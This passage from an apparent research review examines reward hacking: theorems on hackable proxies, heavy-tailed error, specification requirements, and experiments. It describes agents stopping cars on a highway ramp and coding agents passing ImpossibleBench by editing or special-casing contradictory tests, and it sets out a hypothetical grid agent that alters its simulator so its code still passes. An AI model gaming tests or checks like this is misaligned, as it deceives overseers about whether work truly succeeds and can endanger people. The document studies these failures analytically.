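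An incomplete proxy can pass this test. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values the three rooms equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot might leave the kitchen dirty, but a combination with a higher score never has fewer clean rooms.

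A proxy that ranks individual options correctly can still misrank policies that involve chance. Suppose three options have true values of 0, 4 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 6 and 10. If the agent always picks a single option, a higher score means a higher true value. But the agent could also toss a coin between the worst option and the best, which gives an average true value of 5 and an average score of 5. Switching from the coin toss to the middle option raises the score from 5 to 6 but lowers the true value from 5 to 4. If the scores of 0 and 10 stay fixed, the only way to prevent all such reversals is to score the middle option at exactly 4, which makes the proxy the same as the true objective.

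Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. The same holds for the set of policies that score close to the maximum and the set of policies that are nearly deterministic, because the result applies to any set that contains all the small variations around some policy.

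Skalse and colleagues show that when the set of policies is finite, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and still tells some of them apart. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their theorem had omitted. If one plots each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. If they did, every policy would behave on average like a mixture of the same two. The theorem also establishes only that some unhackable proxy exists, so a particular test suite may still be hackable.

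Language models usually sample their answers at random, and training adjusts the probabilities in small steps, so the pessimistic result is the one that applies to them. That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the reversal in the coin-toss example loses only one point, yet the definition counts it the same as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts cases where the better policy has a low score and it isn't a concern if training misses it, such as an agent that could solve climate change but is learning to wash dishes. They also note that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking.

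Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) give a definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), that is closer to what a user would care about. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the current way of doing things. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If we ignore the correlation requirement and use the starting point as the reference, the recommender's proxy would be hackable from (3, 3, 6, 6) but not from (1, 1, 1, 1).

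### How heavy the tail of the error is

A proxy can correlate with the true value across ordinary answers and still give a bad answer the highest score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three outputs whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy also rewards an irrelevant feature that the third output has a lot of, so it scores the outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third output is rare, so the proxy looks informative in a random sample, but anyone who keeps only the highest-scoring output gets the worst one.

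El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study when this happens. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the measured score as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the true value and $\xi$ is the error. Then they keep only the answers whose score exceeds some threshold and ask what happens to the average of $G$ as the threshold rises. The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

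For a simple illustration, suppose half of all answers are good and worth 1, and the other half are bad and worth 0. To reach a score of $m$, a good answer needs an error of at least $m-1$, and a bad answer needs an error of at least $m$. The share of good answers among those that reach the threshold is therefore

$$\frac{P(\xi \ge m-1)}{P(\xi \ge m-1) + P(\xi \ge m)}.$$

The table gives this share for three kinds of error. The normal errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With exponential errors, the chance of an error of at least $x$ falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time $x$ increases by 1. With power-law errors, that chance is $1/x^3$ for $x$ of 1 or more, so doubling $x$ divides it by eight. In the last column, good answers have normal errors and bad answers have power-law errors.

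| Score needed | Normal | Exponential | Power law | Power law for bad answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% | 8% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% | about 0% |

With normal errors, more selection keeps helping, because errors of at least 4 are about 43 times as rare as errors of at least 3. With exponential errors, it stops helping but does no harm. With power-law errors, it helps at first and then reverses those gains, because large errors are not much rarer than slightly smaller ones. There are only 1.33 errors of at least 10 for every error of at least 11. At that point, nearly all the selection is for large errors, which good and bad answers have about equally often.

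El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the same pattern holds when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stronger, the average true value rises and then levels off if errors are exponential, but if errors follow a power law, it rises and then falls back to the average of the unselected answers. If the true value also has a power-law tail, the result depends on which tail is heavier. A very high score remains good evidence of quality if exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error, but selecting harder eventually lowers the average true value if exceptional error is more common.

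Strong selection can backfire even when the score correlates highly with true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that at a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about 14%. Keeping the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume errors with heavy tails, and normally distributed errors allow far stronger selection.

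In these results, the size of the error doesn't depend on how good the answer is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case where it does, and the worst outcomes have the heaviest error tail. As selection increases, the true value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality. The last column of the table shows a mild version of this, and may also be the closest to reward hacking, since the same property that makes a lookup table bad makes it score far above its true value.

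Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, further examine dependence between the true value and the error. If both are normal and the true value varies more than the error, optimizing the score keeps increasing the true value, whatever the correlation between the two. The paper calls this benign because the answers keep improving even though the score becomes uninformative among the top ones. In a second case, where large errors tend to come with low true values, the true value falls towards its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. In the paper's formula, doubling the score threshold divides the average true value by 4 for one heavy tail and by 16 for a lighter one. Predicting the effect of optimization therefore requires knowing whether large errors tend to come with low true values, as well as how heavy the error's tail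 is.

It is hard to say which case applies to a real system. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored them with a measure that had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal but underestimated how addicted users would become. The version that did best on the measure scored 61,099 but had a true value of 986, while the best available true value was 56,539. They describe this result as suggestive, which seems right because it comes from a toy model with one flaw, which they chose.

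Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or find the point at which optimization turns harmful. They add that human preferences have many dimensions along which an error could grow. Being unable to measure the tail is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make heavy tails likely, because an unmeasured tail could belong in any row or column of the table. Experts can also learn something about the tail by examining the highest-scoring answers, even if they could never write down everything they were looking for.

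### Whether the theorems apply to code

The proof of Theorem 1 requires a score that always rises with more of what the proxy includes. A pass/fail test suite doesn't meet this condition, because the score stops rising once a program passes every test. Suppose the recommender only had to reach a total of 10 for revenue and engagement quality. The states (5, 5, 5, 5), (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 0, 0) would all pass, though they are worth 20, 14.1 and 10 respectively. The check scores them equally, so the outcome depends on what the optimizer tends to produce anyway.

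According to a lemma by Cross and colleagues, strong optimization guarantees a bad outcome, whichever optimizer is used, only if every outcome with the top score is bad. If even one correct program passes the tests, failure is possible but not guaranteed. In the finite version of their model, which limits the share of outcomes the proxy can misjudge, the proxy guarantees the worst result only if it misjudges every outcome that people consider perfect, plus at least one more. Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, and a test suite would have to reject all of them. The contest problem in *EvilGenie* whose test accepted a single arbitrary pair came close to rejecting every correct solution, but ordinary tests don't.

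Something other than the tests still determines which passing program the agent submits. If a developer also rewards speed or low cost, the agent has a reason to skimp on whatever the tests don't cover, and the score is open-ended again. Many measures of software are open-ended from the start. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to maximize test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. The agent can write tests that run every line and check nothing. An agent told to make code fast can likewise produce fast code that is impossible to maintain. The theorems fit these cases much better than a fixed set of tests.

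The theorems also assume that tested and untested qualities compete for the same resources. In the model, the robot can reduce any unmentioned attribute without affecting the mentioned ones. In code, tested and untested qualities often improve together. A programmer who fixes a bug in a shared function to pass one test also fixes it for every untested input that uses the function, and a program that handles untested inputs badly will often fail some of the tests too. Special-casing breaks this connection, because an agent can hard-code the expected outputs and pass the tests without improving anything else. How well the theorems apply to code therefore depends partly on whether the agent can see those outputs.

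A more competent model may also have more resources to divide up. If the recommender's limit doubled from 100 to 200, fully optimizing revenue and engagement quality would end at (10, 10, 0, 0). The total value would be 20, which equals the best balanced result under the old limit, even though the proxy still ignores half of what matters. The best balanced result under the new limit would be 28.3, so the loss from using the incomplete proxy would grow from 5.9 to 8.3 even as the user became better off. This is a failure compared with what was possible, but not compared with what the user had before. More resources would not reliably protect the user if an attribute missing from the proxy could fall without limit.

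The outcome also depends on how far optimization goes. The theorems describe what happens eventually and give no rate. In the recommender, the true value stays above its starting level of 18 until the proxy has made about 90% of its possible gain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a different model, that a sufficiently constrained agent can still improve on the present state with an imperfect proxy. Real training runs and coding agents usually stop long before they reach the best possible score. This may be part of the reason that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like the collapse of the whole task, as Wang and colleagues observe. But a stronger optimizer gets further before it stops, so a stopping point that was safe for one model may not be safe for a stronger one.

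Heavy-tailed error can matter for test suites even though a test score has a maximum. The error is the score minus the true value, so it can be enormous if the true value is very low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly argue that when the measure has no long tail of its own, the tail of the error is essentially the tail of the harm. The harm is limited for a program that only sorts numbers and returns a list, but it may be much larger for an agent that can delete files or spend money, even though the tests would still pass.

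The mathematics therefore supports premise 2 most strongly when an optimizer pushes an open-ended score a long way and can raise it by neglecting something the score leaves out. An agent with days to make a program as fast as possible is in roughly that position. When an agent has to pass a fixed set of tests, the theorems don't settle whether a stronger model is more likely to deliver a program that passes but doesn't work as intended. That depends on how often the model writes passing programs that work and passing programs that don't, which has to be measured by experiment.

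## How much more specification stronger optimization calls for

The theorems about incomplete objectives don't show how much more complete a specification must be to make a stronger optimizer safe. Three papers from 2026 quantify this, but they measure specification in different units: comparisons between answers, bits of information, and qualities that a check covers.

### Preference comparisons

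Developers often specify what they want through examples. People mark the better of two answers, and the developer trains a scoring model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The comparisons are the specification, and the reward model is the check. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how many comparisons a given amount of optimization pressure calls for. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data in their earlier experiments but found no clean formula for its effect.

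Let $M$ be the number of comparisons and $K$ the optimization pressure in nats. The gain is how much better the selected answers are, by the true standard, than the unselected model's answers. Aouad and colleagues prove that

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among the answers. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $K$ is smaller, the developer could optimize harder and still improve the answers. If the data term is smaller, extra pressure brings no further benefit. They therefore advise setting $K$ near $\ln(pM)$.

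In the model, each possible answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, so $p$ describes how widely a comparison applies. If $p$ is 1, every answer that people have compared is a candidate for every prompt. If $p$ is 0.01, only one in 100 of those answers is relevant to a given prompt, so the developer needs at least 100 times as many comparisons.

The logarithm arises because the data cover a limited number of answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The optimizer has no information about the quality of any other answer, so it can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. When quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 answers is on average no more than 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 no more than 3.7, so here ten times the data raises the limit by only 0.7 standard deviations.

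The rule implies that a developer needs about $e^K/p$ comparisons to make use of $K$ nats. Each additional nat multiplies that number by $e$, about 2.7. If $p$ is 1, best-of-1,000 sampling (5.9 nats) requires about 370 comparisons, and best-of-60,000 (10 nats) requires about 22,000.

These figures are minimums, and they are rounded; the exact bound would allow half as many comparisons. The procedure that Aouad and colleagues prove sufficient takes far more. It selects a set of answers and compares every pair, so $M$ comparisons rank only about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, and each further nat multiplies the comparisons needed by 7.4. Under the same assumptions, best-of-1,000 would take about 67,000 comparisons and best-of-60,000 about 243 million. Some of these comparisons are needed only because the pairs are fixed in advance. A knock-out tournament finds the best of 1,000 answers in 999 comparisons,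 whereas comparing every pair takes 499,500. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work the case where people choose later comparisons based on the results of earlier ones.

Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws and raises the minimum number of comparisons by the same factor. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 therefore raises the minimum sixtyfold. The comparisons per answer scored don't have to rise, but the comparisons per answer delivered do, because the developer keeps only one answer from each batch. The same increase in draws raises the ceiling on the gain from 3.4 standard deviations to 4.5.

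*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also ties the amount of data needed to how far optimization moves the model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper proposes a variant, PEPO, whose guarantee depends on the largest factor by which the target policy makes any answer more likely than it was in the data. If the target policy is best-of-n sampling from the model that produced the data, that factor is at most n. The corresponding guarantee for ordinary DPO depends on a worst case over all policies, not just the target. The amount of data a developer needs can therefore depend on the optimizer's design as well as its strength.

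### Testing the square-root law

To test their formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its choices. They raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 pairs of answers for each. On 128 new prompts, they then used the proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers per prompt (about 8 nats) and recorded the highest average score the judge gave.

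The peak gain grew very slowly with the data. A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ had an $R^2$ of 97% to 99% across the three proxy sizes, so it accounted for nearly all the variation. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $M$ had an $R^2$ of only 57%. Adding noise to the judge's choices, which changed a third of the labels, lowered the square-root curve's $R^2$ only to about 95% or 96%.

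This is good evidence for strongly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), since the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the amount of pressure at which it occurs, so they only indirectly support the advice about setting $K$. The judge was a model, so the experiment doesn't show whether human preferences behave the same way.

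The theory's weakest assumption is that answers are independent, meaning that learning one answer is good reveals nothing about any other beyond what the comparison itself implies. If that were true, a reward model would be useless, because it has to score answers that nobody has compared. In the experiment, none of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so the proxies must have generalized from features of the answers they had seen. The theory represents all of this generalization with the single number $p$.

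If a reward model can learn a lesson from one comparison that applies to thousands of answers, such as that invented citations are bad, the requirement could grow much more slowly than $e^K$. The experiment gives little reason to expect this, since returns diminished steeply even though the proxies could generalize. Larger reward models might do better, but they might also learn a wrong lesson that applies just as widely.

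The theorem also limits only how much improvement the data can support, not how much harm an optimizer does when a developer exceeds that limit. In the formula, the gain stops rising. With an actual reward model it may fall, as Gao and colleagues found, but nothing in the theory represents an answer that wipes a disk or causes an accident. A developer with too few comparisons may just get a model that is less good than it could have been.

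### Bits needed to avoid a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider danger directly in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They measure specification by mutual information, the number of bits the proxy reveals about the true objective. If a designer conveys the objective through a fixed-length message, such as written rules, code or human choices, the message must contain at least that many bits. A single choice between two options conveys at most one bit.

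The paper defines catastrophe by comparing an agent that doesn't know how to act with one that doesn't know what people want. A robot controlled by a randomly initialized neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary objective, such as a score that a random network assigns to its camera images, would rearrange the world in pursuit of something nobody wants. A catastrophe is performance below some threshold between these two levels, so it requires competence. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings can't reliably bring about a terrible outcome.

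Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective counts outages and requires the code to pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any particular failure after identifying it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

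Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information $I$ that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right).$$

$V^\dagger$ is the catastrophe threshold. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true value that results when a fully informed agent pursues the best objective anyone could write without knowing what the designer wants. $d(a\|b)$ is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin with probability $a$ of heads and one with probability $b$. Each outcome has an average chance, over the situations an agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these averages.

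A special case in the paper shows where the two factors come from. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. Only one group will be reachable, and the designer doesn't know which one when writing the objective. The agent will pick the highest-scoring outcome in that group. For the agent to be safe most of the time, the objective must rank a safe outcome highest in most groups. Ranking one safe outcome above all others isn't enough, because that outcome will almost certainly be out of reach.

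Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. Then $d(0.5\|0.001)$ is about 4 bits per group. For a million groups, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or 500 kilobytes, which is roughly the length of a novel in plain text. For a billion groups, it would need about a thousand novels' worth of text.

Marklund and colleagues give much larger estimates. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts only the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it completely. It would give terabytes per group only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion. They could be that rare if any possible string of data counts as an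 outcome, because nearly all such strings are noise. But most of the information would then be needed to distinguish an ordinary world from noise, and the designer shouldn't have to supply that.

### Information from pretraining

A language model learns much about the ordinary world, and about what people like and dislike, from its training text before anyone gives it a task. There are two ways to fit this pretraining into the theorem. One is to count the text as part of the designer's message. The minimum number of bits stays the same, but most of them come from text that no expert had to write for the purpose. The other is to treat pretraining as narrowing the range of objectives the agent might pursue without further instruction. An objective drawn from that range would be less harmful than an arbitrary one, so $\bar V$ would be higher.

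The second approach can greatly reduce how much the designer has to specify. If pretraining raises the share of safe outcomes in the special case from one in 1,000 to 40%, by excluding what no person would want, the designer needs only about 0.03 bits per group to reach 50%. For a million groups, that is about 29,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes, which an expert could write in a couple of pages.

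Pretraining plausibly supplies much of this information. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how long a program has to be to make a model perform well at a task. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt pretrained models to mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. Training the models further reduced the required length to less than one kilobyte. But these figures measure benchmark performance, and much of what the short programs drew on was probably skill. They don't show that a few kilobytes would be enough to keep a strong optimizer safe.

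*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) comes closer to specifying an objective. In its method, language models read a plain-language description of a task and propose possible features for a reward function. The method then elicits preferences over imagined courses of events and builds the reward function from them. Even when those preferences came only from the description, the resulting reward functions were better aligned than ones a model wrote directly. Both approaches started from the same description, so a specification's length is a poor guide to how much of its author's intention ends up in the objective.

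What a model learns from pretraining can also be skewed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) compared 10 leading open-weight reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama models favoured "agency" and those on Google's Gemma models favoured "communion", two broad categories that psychologists use to describe values. The difference appeared even when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and it was surprisingly durable when the source and amount of data changed. A designer may therefore need extra information, possibly more than expected, to correct what a model learned in pretraining.

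### Independent outcomes and the effect of reach

The theorem has the same weakness as the one about comparisons. It assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into categories whose members all have the same value. The relevant probability is then that of reaching some member of a category. They argue that this grouping makes little difference if the members of a category are all reachable in the same circumstances, which they acknowledge is an extreme assumption.

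Without it, the minimum can be much lower. Suppose a category contains a million outcomes, each reachable one time in a million, independently of the others. The agent can then reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ falls from a million to 1.6. Broad categories such as "the backups are intact" probably work more like this, because there are many ways to leave backups intact and circumstances rarely rule out all of them. A designer who can describe what matters in broad terms may not need a long contingency plan.

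The theorem also doesn't give a rate at which the requirement rises with capability. It concerns only an agent that knows its environment completely and finds the best possible policy, not agents of intermediate capability. Giving the agent more tools, with everything else in the formula unchanged, even lowers the minimum, because the agent can reach each outcome more often and $p_{\text{att}}$ rises. In the special case, an agent that could always reach every outcome would need only one safe outcome at the top of the list. More tools might also make the worst outcomes worse, but the formula's other terms would have to account for that. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a perfect optimizer may need a great deal of information, not that each new model needs more than the last.

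### Tools and the number of qualities to check

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a rate at which the need for specification grows as an agent gains tools, and that rate rises. They start from Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model, in which workers neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and the check measures only some of them. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured ones, even if it shares the designer's aims to some degree. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about unmentioned attributes, but here the neglect is usually partial.

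The rate comes from counting the qualities. Each of the agent's $T$ tools adds at least one, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds at least one more, such as whether the agent passes the output of one to the other properly. If a fraction $a$ of the pairs interact, the number of qualities is at least

$$T + a\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

When $a$ is 0.5, going from 10 tools to 40 raises this from 32.5 to 430. The table also shows what happens if a developer covers every quality at 10 tools and then increases the checking budget in proportion to the number of tools.

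| Tools | Qualities to check | Qualities the budget covers | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 100% |
| 20 | 115 | 65 | 57% |
| 40 | 430 | 130 | 30% |
| 160 | 6,520 | 520 | 8% |

Wang and Huang prove that the share covered falls towards zero whenever the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They think budgets normally do grow that slowly. Connecting one more tool takes about the same work each time, but testing it with all the existing tools takes more work as their number grows.

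Their argument requires $a$ to stay constant as the number of tools grows. They justify this by noting that if no tools interacted, there would be no point in combining them. That rules out an $a$ of zero, but $a$ could still shrink as tools are added. With 10 tools and an $a$ of 0.5, each tool interacts with 4.5 others on average. With 40 tools and the same $a$, each would interact with 19.5. If each tool still interacted with only 4.5 others, 40 tools would have 130 qualities to check, four times as many as 10 tools, and a budget proportional to the number of tools would cover them all. Software engineers often try to limit interactions for this reason.

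The proof also assumes that checking each quality takes at least some fixed amount of work. This is doubtful, because one general rule can cover many qualities. An expert has to write the rule that the agent may not write outside the project folder only once for it to apply to every pair of tools that can write files. The condition that a sorted list contains each value as many times as the original does covers infinitely many lists. The assumption is more realistic when each interaction fails in its own way, for instance when one tool reports prices in dollars and another reads them as euros.

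Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that a single reward model could score all of an agent's work without anyone listing the qualities. They reply that such a model gives the agent only one number, so it controls one quality and leaves the rest unchecked. But one number can depend on every quality. If the owner of Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot scores it by how many of the three rooms are clean, the robot receives a single number and still loses a point for each room it neglects. A check covers a quality if the score falls when that quality gets worse, however many numbers the check returns. A real reward model would probably get some of the weights wrong, and Cross and colleagues showed that this can be serious, but this inaccuracy doesn't automatically grow with the square of the number of tools.

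A falling share of covered qualities also doesn't have to mean more harm. Wang and Huang claim that the severity of reward hacking rises without bound, but the earlier proof they rely on compares the agent's effort only with the ideal, not across levels of coverage. A small example within their model shows that the loss can shrink as coverage falls. Suppose there are 100 equally important qualities, the value of each is the square root of the effort put into it, and the agent gives measured qualities twice the weight of unmeasured ones. If the check measures 50 of the qualities, misdirected effort loses 5.1% of the achievable value. If it measures 10, the loss is 3.5%, and if it measures only one, the loss is 0.5%, because the check then hardly affects how the agent divides its effort. This result depends on the agent giving some weight to unmeasured qualities, which their model assumes.

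The paper reports no experiment, but it proposes giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the qualities that the check ignores. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, includes a tool based on Wang and Huang's theory. The user lists the qualities that matter and marks which test prompts address each one, and the software estimates which qualities are at risk. It then adjusts for the number of tools with a rule of thumb based on all possible combinations of tools instead of pairs. Ten tools have 45 pairs but 1,024 combinations, including the empty one. With 10 tools, the adjustment raises any initial risk score above about 0.15 to the maximum of 1. The estimate may help users find neglected qualities, but it isn't evidence of how fast the danger grows.

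Wang and Huang also conjecture a capability threshold. Below it, the agent takes the check as given and only shifts its effort towards what the check measures. Above it, the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to assess, because further effort on the work itself brings diminishing returns. Just above the threshold, a more capable agent could leave its designer worse off. They say they haven't proved this. The argument needs an extra assumption, that a check never covers more as the agent becomes more capable, and one step of the proof is incomplete. The conjecture is the only part of their paper in which competence makes a check less effective. Their proofs about coverage concern the number of tools.

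### Comparing the rates

| Result | What "stronger" means | What counts as specification | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues | More selection or training against the check | Preference comparisons | Multiplies by about 2.7 with each nat |
| *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* | Complete knowledge of the environment and perfect optimization | Bits about the true objective | One minimum, with no rate |
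| Wang and Huang | More tools | Qualities that the check measures | Grows with the square of the number of tools |

The rates look more alike when measured in hours of work. Suppose a comparison takes one minute and specifying a quality takes one hour. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 would raise the minimum from about 6 hours to about 370, and going from 10 tools to 40 would raise it from 32.5 hours to 430. A large company could manage either, but not the 4 million hours it would take to compare every pair of answers for 60,000 draws.

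Bits are harder to convert into specification effort, because the same information can take very different amounts of work to convey. At one bit per comparison, the 4 million bits in the special case would take at least 66,000 hours of comparisons. Written as text, they would fill a novel, which one person can write in a few years. If the model already knew most of what was in the text, a few pages might be enough. The number of bits required could therefore rise a lot with little change in specification effort, or the reverse.

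All three results depend on how much one piece of specification covers, represented by $p$ for comparisons, $p_{\text{att}}$ for outcomes and $a$ for tools. None of the papers measures this value for a working coding agent. The rates also leave out the most familiar kind of improvement, in which a new model is better at the work while the tests and tools stay the same.

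## How models of different strength treat the same tests

The most direct way to test premise 2 is to keep a check the same and change only the model. Several groups of researchers have done this. Stronger models delivered more false passes than weaker ones in some experiments and fewer in others. Differences in what the researchers counted and in whether an honest solution could pass at all explain much of this apparent disagreement.

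### Larger networks and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulated settings. The agents drove cars on a highway, set a city's COVID restrictions, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards and paired each with a true reward that they did not use in training. They then varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting, while keeping the flawed rewards the same.

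In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size because the agent switched strategies. One example is a highway where cars join from a ramp. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. Stopping them can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If all 20 drive at 50 miles per hour after merging, the average is 50. If the 2 stay on the ramp and the other 18 drive at 60, the average is 54, even though the 2 stopped cars never finish their journeys.

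Sudden shifts are a problem for anyone who relies on trial runs with a smaller model. Such trials would not have shown that the highway reward was dangerous. Measuring the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one wouldn't always help either. The correlation was negative in the highway case but positive in the other settings that Pan and colleagues tested, and agents exploited the flawed reward in some of those too.

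The five failures aren't equally convincing. In the diabetes case, the agent was rewarded for low health risk, while the true reward was low cost. Larger networks did better at preventing dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. This is a failure for a patient who can't afford the insulin, but many other patients would prefer the larger network's treatment.

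The kind of flaw also seemed to matter. The true reward fell in only one of the four cases where the reward covered the right things but weighted them wrongly. It fell in three of the four cases where the reward measured something different from what the designer wanted or left a concern out, and in the one case where the reward covered only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to settle this, and the result can depend on what "stronger" means. On Riverraid, larger networks did no harm with a wrongly weighted reward, but longer training on one first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

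These agents learned everything they knew about the task from the flawed reward. Nothing else in their training indicated that cars on a ramp are supposed to reach the highway, so a more competent agent could only be better at raising the score. A language model, by contrast, has some knowledge of roads from its training text.

In the same year, Gao and colleagues got a different result with language models, where the larger model over-optimized no more than the smaller one. Both had first learned from human demonstrations, and the larger one gave better answers before any optimization, so it had less to gain from the scoring model. It also moved away from its starting point more slowly, with a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps. The researchers suggest that extra size may only have made the model better at imitating the demonstrations. Results were similar with scoring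 models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

The larger model was only five times the size of the smaller one, a small difference compared with the range Pan and colleagues covered, so a larger difference might have had an effect. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the scoring model on purpose, and that the trends they found may not hold for models that can.

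### Tests that contradict the instructions

By 2025, coding agents could read a test file and work out what would pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often they used this ability to cheat. It changed the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions had to fail, so any pass was a violation, and nobody had to judge whether the agent had cheated.

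One task is to count the integers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k equal to 3, the answer is 2, because only 12 and 18 qualify. In a one-off change, the researchers replaced a single expected value, in this case changing 2 to 3. In a conflicting change, they kept the original test and added another with a different expected result for the same input, which contradicts both the original test and the instructions.

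The tasks were 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real bugs in open-source projects from SWE-bench Verified, each in both versions. For the bugs, Zhong and colleagues removed any altered task whose tests could pass with the known correct fix or with the code left unchanged. The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to leave them unedited, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

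OpenAI's GPT-5, the best-performing of the eight models, passed 76% of the one-off bug tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. One-off tasks may be easier to cheat on because they need only one special case, whereas conflicting tasks require two results for the same input. GPT-5 passed only 3 of the 103 one-off contest problems (2.9%).

More capable models generally cheated more on the bug tasks, which supports premise 2. Anthropic's models showed the opposite trend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on 70% of the one-off bug tasks, while the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 54% and 48%. OpenAI's models showed less improvement. More capable models therefore don't necessarily cheat more, and a developer's training choices may be able to outweigh the effect of greater capability.

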